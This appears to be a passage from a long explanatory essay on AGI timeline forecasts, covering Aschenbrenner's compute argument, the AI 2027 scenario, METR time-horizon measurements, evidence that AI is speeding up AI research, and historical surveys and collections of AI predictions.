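He started from two OpenAI models. He compared GPT-2, released in 2019, to a preschooler, because it could barely count to five. He compared GPT-4, released in 2023, to a smart high-school student, because it beat most of them in exams. Between the two, effective compute had grown by 4.5 to six orders of magnitude. He expected computing and algorithms each to keep contributing about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute would grow tenfold a year. From GPT-4's release to the end of 2027 is about 4.8 years, which gives a factor of

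10^4.8 ≈ 60,000.

His best guess was 100,000. Either figure is about as large as the increase between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so he expected a second jump of similar size, from the level of a high-school student to above that of people with PhDs.

Aschenbrenner also expected gains from removing obvious handicaps, which he called "unhobbling". One handicap was that the models of 2024 answered almost at once. He estimated that they could make good use of only a few hundred words of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. He guessed that a little training with rewards might let them use millions of words, equivalent to months.

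As a timing argument, this has three premises:

- Diagnosis: models fall short of AGI because they have too little effective compute and lack memory, tools and time to think.
- Date: developers will supply enough of these by the end of 2027.
- Nothing else: no other shortage, such as a shortage of text to train on, will stop progress before then.

The diagnosis depends heavily on the comparison with children. The trend in computing does not show how many orders of magnitude separate a high-school student from a researcher. GPT-4 was also not much like a student, since it knew more than any student but did not keep learning. Aschenbrenner used this analogy in place of Cotra's figure for the brain, which was a doubtful estimate of how much computing is enough.

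His forecast about unhobbling was very good. Three months later OpenAI released o1, a model trained with rewards to reason at length before answering, and by 2025 programmers were using models that worked on their own for long stretches. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall far behind.

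### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a dated scenario of the following few years. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. OpenBrain has a superhuman AI programmer by March 2027 and uses it to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, within about a year.

The premise that nothing else is missing thus becomes the claim that automated researchers will quickly supply anything that is missing. Aschenbrenner had similarly suggested that millions of automated researchers could do a decade's work on algorithms in a year or less. If so, the date of AGI depends mainly on when AI can do AI research.

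In a New York Times column reprinted in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo said he expected AI to be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". But a note added to the scenario in November 2025 says that 2027 was only the most likely single year, and that its authors' medians were somewhat later. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a probability of 20% and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely year, but in that forecast AGI will probably arrive later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman programmer.

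### Money, electricity and memory chips

The date premise depends on developers continuing to buy more computing. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. Some of this spending is for other purposes, but most of the increase is for AI. If the total kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of the American economy. Growth will therefore have to slow by about then.

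Aschenbrenner made this point himself. He expected developers to build clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and thought going much higher would be hard. Chips were also improving unusually fast because engineers were redesigning them for AI, which they can only do once. He concluded that if the 2020s did not produce AGI, it might be a long way off. His argument is therefore a reason to think AGI more likely this decade, but less likely in the 2030s if it has not come by then.

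Electricity and chips could limit the growth of compute before money does. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which xAI built, as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 developers could probably find enough power, chips and data for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI did not predict that anyone would pay for such a run. Power and chip manufacturing were the tightest limits in the study.

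AI chips also need very fast memory, because they have to fetch a model's parameters repeatedly as the model produces text. Only three companies make nearly all of this memory, and a new factory takes years to build. One of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. Shortages like this raise prices and delay data centres, though the delay from shortages alone is more likely to be months than decades.

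### The supply of text

Aschenbrenner considered a shortage of data the most serious threat to his forecast. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The largest public collection of web pages held over 100 trillion, but removing duplicates cut it to about 30 trillion. By the DeepMind rule that text should grow in proportion to a model's size, a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times as much text, or 150 trillion tokens. A developer would have to train on all 30 trillion five times to reach that total. Repetition helps at first, but Aschenbrenner cited research in which it added almost nothing after 16 passes.

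He thought developers would find a way round this, though he acknowledged "a very real chance things stall out". He was optimistic because people learn much more than models do from the same book. They read a page or two, think, talk to a friend, and try problems until they get one right, while a model in training passes through the text quickly.

Developers have since had models do something similar. A model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, a program checks the results, and training reinforces the attempts that worked. This produces new training material without new human-written text, but it works best where results can be checked quickly, so it suits writing code better than running a company. Lifland still expects a shortage of data to delay AI a little where models cannot fully rely on material they generate themselves.

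### Ord's expected slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord, in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He had argued that much of the progress since 2024 came from training models with rewards and letting them think longer, and that neither can keep growing so quickly. Training with rewards at first used a tiny share of a model's training compute, so developers could multiply it many times at little cost. Once it uses as much compute as the rest of training, each further tenfold increase is very expensive. Thinking longer raises the cost of every answer. From OpenAI's published charts, Ord estimated that it takes about 10,000 times as much training with rewards to improve a model as much as letting it think 100 times longer does.

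Some evidence supports his view that training runs did not simply keep getting larger. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, though they stressed that they were very unsure. Models had still improved a great deal in the year since GPT-4.5's release, so either larger runs were less necessary than Aschenbrenner thought or the companies had found substitutes for them.

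Ord's critics reply that better algorithms can keep progress going as spending slows. Their best evidence is that METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, found progress speeding up at Anthropic in 2026 without faster growth in training compute. But if the MIT group is right, part of the gain from algorithms depends on large training runs. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, also expects the growth of computing and research staff to slow. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will be able to do its own research before that happens.

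### How METR measures time horizons

To forecast when AI will be able to do research, people need a measure of ability that has not reached its ceiling. METR proposed one in 2025, the time horizon. It works like this:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in programming, and measures how long skilled people take to do each one.
2. A model attempts every task several times.
3. METR fits a curve to the share of attempts that succeed.

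One way to write the curve is

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, and k says how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works for two hours. It may finish in five minutes a task that takes a person two hours, and then fail at the next one.

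METR's figures have risen very fast.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's update of January 2026, reports that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The two rates give very different dates when projected from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, as shown below.

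| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 196 days | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |

Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to count as an automated researcher or programmer. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo reported that he had cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of one doubling every four months, that brought his forecast date forward by about six months without any change in the trend. By August he and his colleagues called this a huge weakness of the method and doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to a fully automated programmer.

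METR's measurements have become unreliable for the strongest models. METR has few tasks that take a person more than a day, so a strong model's result depends on whether it passes a handful of them. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it estimated a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%. In May it said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

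### Fifty per cent and eighty per cent

METR also reports the horizon at 80% reliability, because a programmer who fails half the time needs close supervision. For Opus 4.5 this was 27 minutes, about a tenth of its horizon at 50%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a slightly older OpenAI model, had a much shorter horizon at 50% but a slightly longer one, 32 minutes, at 80%. The faster trend therefore partly reflects models that sometimes succeed at long tasks but have not become reliable at short ones.

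If both horizons grow at the same rate, a tenfold gap between them means a delay of log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, or ten months at 89 days per doubling and 21 months at 196 days. Reaching 99% reliability, which many jobs require, would take longer.

In August 2025 Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* judged it unlikely that models would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Progress has been faster since then, but it has not shown the judgement to be wrong.

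METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since a program must be able to score the results. In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on time horizons with new data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that the real tasks AI completed were far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 had predicted. These data are better evidence about jobs than any test, but they cover only a few months, and staff may give AI short tasks out of habit or caution when it could do longer ones.

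### Mathematics, games and open-ended research

Language models have improved very quickly on tests with definite answers. Problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, take specialists days or weeks. When Epoch AI released that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier too easy to be useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that in November one of Anthropic's mathematicians claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis is perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, Anthropic later cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

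If the proof holds up, it easily meets Simon and Newell's 1957 standard of an important new theorem. It would also be strong evidence against the view that models can only rearrange what people have written. But mathematical proof is the clearest example of work that a computer can check.

The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a model in simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that no leading model scored above 1% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

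Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different set-up. The lower score came from a test in which ARC Prize connected every model to the games with the same software. For the higher score, it used features that OpenAI had designed to manage what information the model keeps available during a long game. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, but the higher one is also informative because customers can use such software. It suggests that much of what Astra lacked was a good way to keep track of what it had learned, which is a clear case of Aschenbrenner's unhobbling. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

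Research results can't be checked against a list of known answers. In a July 2026 study, Peter Kirgis, who has worked with Sayash Kapoor, and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering on their own, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When one case was repeated with another company's model, the outcome was similar. Two cases are very few, and better models have since been released, but the results fit Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains.

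A newer test points the other way. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), a group called P-Zero Research compared models with 24 experts on eight tasks from AI development, to measure the judgement needed to design experiments and interpret the results. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts' baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The test does not cover choosing which problem to work on, where a researcher's judgement arguably matters most.

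### Whether scaling makes a theory of the mind unnecessary

Aschenbrenner thought a model's abilities would keep growing with its effective compute, whether or not anybody understood why. He could point to earlier doubts that had proved wrong. In 2021 "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" introduced a test of competition mathematics and argued that larger models alone would probably not be enough to do well on it, and that new algorithms were likely to be necessary. The best score rose from about 5% to over 90% within three years. In 2022 Yann LeCun, whose network had read digits in 1989, said that even a "GPT-5000" would not be able to reason about simple physical events, but GPT-4 did so the following year.

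LeCun has not changed his mind about the larger question. In September 2026 he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants machines to learn from video and other sensations how the world behaves, and to plan by predicting what their actions will do. He has supported this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, so the child has seen

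16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes.

That is about twice as much as the text used to train a model such as LLaMa-3.1-405B, and hardly any of it appears in books. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth become just as intelligent as sighted people, so the number of bytes is weak evidence of how much data a mind needs.

Gary Marcus, who had argued alongside Lenat for explicit knowledge, also thinks scaling is not enough. In November 2025 he called AI 2027 "a work of fiction" in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, and wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027. Richard Sutton's dissent is more surprising, since many people use his bitter lesson to defend scaling. In a 2025 interview he objected that language models learn to imitate what people say and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions once they are in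 use.

These critics propose different remedies, but several point to the same gap, the lack of continual learning. Aschenbrenner, who also saw this gap, compared GPT-4 to a bright new employee who had arrived five minutes earlier, and hoped developers could fix the problem by letting the model read all of a company's documents. His best evidence was that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar and a dictionary supplied in the prompt. He admitted that nobody had a good way to turn what a model learns this way into a lasting skill.

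In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a way to measure the gap between current models and AGI, which they defined as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored models on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, including general knowledge, reasoning, speed, and storing new long-term memories. They took these abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists derived from a century of intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with both scoring zero for storing memories.

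On this definition, knowledge of the mind helps people recognise AGI even if engineers do not need it to build one. The total score is not a good basis for predicting when AGI will arrive, though. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out 29 months apart, reaches 100% in early 2029. But a model could score 90% while still forgetting everything, and an employee with that problem would be less than 90% as useful as a normal one.

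### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025. They gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that reality moved as fast as the scenario. The overall pace was about 65%.

They had expected models to improve from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The best score was 74.5%. Flaws in the test may explain part of the shortfall, since OpenAI later found that many of the problems models kept failing had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Computing power grew mostly on schedule. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace of a central path from their model, but at 66% of the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error.

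The largest miss was on how much AI speeds up AI research, the central step of the argument. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that by Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimate this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. This is a serious objection, because a scenario can be right about revenue and buildings and still be wrong about the feedback that is supposed to produce superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that they had lowered their estimate for early 2025, so the scenario had started from too high a level.

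*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was more favorable. It estimated that reality was only about a month behind the scenario in September 2025, but acknowledged that these early predictions were the easiest to check.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Faster progress explains some of the rise, but they had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one on SWE-bench that had missed. They counted one clear failure among the qualitative predictions, which was that China would merge its AI projects into one.

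Their own dates moved later in 2025 and then earlier again.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI good enough at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for the work. A superhuman AI researcher can do all of AI research, so the last row gives an earlier date for a harder milestone. Marcus had announced the postponement of AI 2027 in the month when the forecast dates were near their latest. Forecasters who revise their dates deserve more trust than those who never do, though readers could fairly complain that these dates follow the news.

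### Extrapolating from faster programmers

In August, the AI Futures Project also tried a method that does not depend on time horizons. Uplift is the number of times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The project assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially, and that a fully automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The wait is then

doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (present uplift − 1)).

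Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months, which gives 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. The table shows how much that date depends on the two inputs.

| Present uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The lowest figure is the top of the range in a METR study of programmers, and the highest comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. Such surveys are weak evidence. In a METR experiment with the tools of early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 19% slower. As with earlier forecasts from hardware, though, a large error about the present moves the date by less than two years if growth continues. There is much less data to support the assumption of steady growth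 than there was for computing in Moravec's time.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to measure the effect more directly. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

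They based this mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had gained points on it since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, AI alone would have made the gains about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast.

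Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, but they need not contradict the result. If half of a research project consists of waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.8.

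Even infinitely fast programmers would then only double the pace.

METR's result is less firm than the headline suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's own warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. Also, on any such index, twice as many points a year means twice the progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress at every level.

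Outsiders cannot settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but said the removed details could help other companies go faster. He also wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

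Mother Jones reported that OpenAI published richer data later that month and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Its researchers still found AI's help valuable, and many of them used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. The two leading companies' results differ, perhaps because Anthropic got more out of AI, or perhaps because the index overstates how capable Anthropic's most recent models are.

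### From a doubled pace to a date

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the study, took the result very seriously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In 2020, her median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI was 2050.

A calculation shows how a doubled pace can lead to such a conclusion. Suppose that the pace of research doubles with every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate. At twice the old pace, the next two years' worth takes 12 months. At four times the old pace, the following two years' worth takes six months, then three, and so on. The total never exceeds 24 months, however many of these steps are added.

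If each step instead adds only half as much speed as the one before, the pace levels off below three times the original, like the shrinking improvements in the dispute over Kurzweil's forecast. One doubling fits both patterns equally well. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind several times during the study and had no confidence in this conclusion. The assumption that no bottleneck will appear is the nothing-else premise, which again has the least evidence of the premises.

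The AI Futures Project updated its forecast within weeks. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that all of its forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They calculated that the acceleration METR had found was five months ahead of AI 2027, on the measure where the scenario had been furthest behind. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warned that some people were overreacting. Much of the change in these forecasts comes from one study of a single company, and most of the forecasters could read only a censored version of that study.

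The project now forecasts what will happen if companies go as fast as they technically can. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. If it does, the absence of AGI at the end of 2027 will not show whether the forecasters were wrong.

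## What collections of past forecasts show

Someone who cannot judge the case for 2027 on its merits can look at how similar forecasts have usually turned out. Several people have collected old forecasts, and others have surveyed AI researchers repeatedly and compared their answers with what happened.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wang and Potter searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for machines with roughly human mental abilities.

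The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "2020 to 2045" would become 2032. If a forecaster named the year by which AI was 50% likely, Armstrong used that year. Some people had predicted only superintelligence, or something slightly below human level, and he used their dates unchanged. He counted 62 predictions as expert because the forecaster worked in AI, software or a related field. The other 33 came from journalists, writers and amateurs.

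The most common forecast put AI about twenty years away. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed the same peak. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise brought no visible benefit, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. The data did not support the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

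The strongest result is that the experts disagreed widely. Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2014 that the experts' dates, excluding those after 2100, had a standard deviation of 26 years. The typical (root-mean-square) error of these dates must therefore be at least 26 years, whatever year AGI arrives.

The resemblance between expert and non-expert predictions is weaker evidence. A journalist who writes that AI is twenty years away has often just interviewed an expert who said so, and the two would then agree even if the expert knew a great deal. There are also only 33 non-expert predictions, so a fairly large difference could go undetected.

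Apart from their data, Armstrong and Sotala expected poor forecasts because experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts AGI may never find out. They also distinguished "grind", steady work whose duration people can estimate fairly well, from insight, such as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which people can hardly date at all. A forecast from computing power treats AGI as grind, but they pointed out that forecasters often left out the nothing-else premise, the step of showing that no new insight was needed.

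### Who was in the collection

Muehlhauser doubted that the collection could support general conclusions. He examined a version with 65 forecasts by individuals, and found that about 70% of them came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 by people whom one man, Alexander Kruel, interviewed in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser counts 29 others, but a total of 65 leaves room for only 19.)

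The people who searched for forecasts worked with MIRI, which had links to two of these groups. Its co-founder Yudkowsky had been active on the futurists' mailing list, and MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Searchers who knew the machine learning community better might have produced a different set of dates. Muehlhauser found several suitable forecasts that the collection had missed, and often found that secondary sources misreported the originals.

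His other objections concern the history people infer from such a collection. Some of the most quoted early forecasts are exaggerated or doubtful, as his checks on Simon's and Minsky's showed. The collection's only forecasts from 1971 to 1992 are the three based on hardware, so hardly any experts published a date in those two decades, and it is misleading to say that they have always thought AGI was twenty years away.

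These objections weaken the statistics more than the evidence of early failures, since Simon, Good and Minsky did publish forecasts that proved wrong. But wrong forecasts by a few optimists in the 1960s are a much smaller record of failure than 95 predictions would suggest.

### What researchers say when asked

A survey avoids part of this problem because it also reaches people who would never publish a forecast. The earliest one Muehlhauser found dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. They said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence:

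- within 20 years: 27%
- in 20 to 50 years: 32%
- in more than 50 years: 42%

By the end of 2022, the first two groups, almost three-fifths of the sample, had been proved wrong. But the largest group was also the most cautious, only five years after Minsky had written that the problem would be substantially solved within a generation. Researchers who published forecasts were apparently more optimistic than their colleagues.

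AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the best-known modern surveys, and Katja Grace has led all four. The group asks some respondents about HLMI and others about what it calls the full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the median year by which researchers gave each a 50% chance. The latest figures are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

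| Answers given in | HLMI | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap makes no sense if people have a settled opinion. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. The gap may arise because the question about occupations follows a list of particular jobs, which may lead people to think of difficulties. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that most respondents had never thought hard about the question and made up an answer on the spot. Many of them work on narrow problems, such as helping robot arms assemble cars.

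The trend is more informative than any single date because the question's wording stayed the same. In 2016 the median researcher expected HLMI in 45 years, and at the end of 2024 in 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to time passing. The other 19 are due to researchers predicting an earlier date, and most of that change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

The samples are also limited. For the latest survey, AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. This may push the median forecast later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that the academics were more sceptical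 of explosive growth than the company staff. The staff see unreleased models first, but they also have more to gain from believing their work will succeed.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters. Under its demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026 the median answer was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

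The condition makes these dates sound earlier than they are. A median of 2050 among futures in which AGI arrives, combined with an 80% chance of such a future, implies a probability of roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

by 2050. The experts also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 question to the panel about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. The Riemann Hypothesis is on the list, so if the proof claimed in November 2026 holds up, the second group was far too cautious.

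Few surveys ask what AGI still requires rather than when it will come. In October 2026, the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers about both. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52% said AGI would take a fundamental discovery, and only 19% thought present methods were enough. Yet 66% said that AGI already existed or would within five years. At least 18% must have given both the first and last of these answers, so some researchers apparently expect the discovery soon. The survey was too small and informal to be good evidence of what the field as a whole thinks.

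### Errors in both directions

No survey of AGI dates can be graded until AGI arrives, but many forecasters have also predicted smaller things.

In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a school essay. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 and found that six were too early and six too late. The researchers' date for a good high-school history essay, 2023, was exactly right. A new set of researchers, surveyed in the summer of 2022, did much worse. Nine milestones arrived sooner than they expected and none later, and they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. They expected a program to play poker at championship level in 2027, although one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, met five of the milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

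Alexander suspects that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. For a task that seems hard but not hopeless, they might say "about six years" in both 2016 and 2022. If AI manages the task in 2023, the 2016 forecasters look wise and the 2022 forecasters look foolish, though both used the same method. The data partly support this. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if people had kept giving the same delay.

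Professional forecasters also underestimated language models. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, arranged a contest to predict scores on two difficult tests a year ahead. A 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog to which Cotra contributes, compares the forecasts with the results. On MATH, the set of competition problems, superforecasters expected the best model to score 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but it scored 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower. The following year, both results fell near the middle of the range he had predicted.

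Forecasters do not always underestimate AI as they did in these cases. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias in forecasts on 69 questions with known answers. The forecasts were too low for test scores but too high for computing power and the number of new research papers. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so they reveal little about AI. About 70% of the forecasts beat a guess that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely, which is a low standard.

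More recent forecasts of test scores have been better. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025 for the end of that year.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: research-level mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: programming | 88% | 80.9% |
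| OSWorld: using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: computer security | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. But even someone who tripled the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would have predicted only $19 billion. The group underestimated revenue even though it was unusually optimistic about AI, with half expecting HLMI by 2030.

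People who expected HLMI by 2030 were also no better at forecasting the year's results than people who expected HLMI later. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how much the tests leave out. Accurate forecasts for a single year therefore lend little support to either person's date for AGI. The low forecasts of 2021 and 2022 also lend little support to any date, since they show that people underestimated language models on particular tasks but don't show how far those tasks are from AGI.

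### Whether past failure predicts failure now

The failure of past AGI forecasts does not show that current ones will fail too, though this is the usual argument from history. Until AGI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed must have failed, and this will still be true the day before it arrives. Similarly, a passenger waiting for a delayed train may guess wrongly ten times that it will come in the next five minutes, but those mistakes don't make the eleventh guess wrong.

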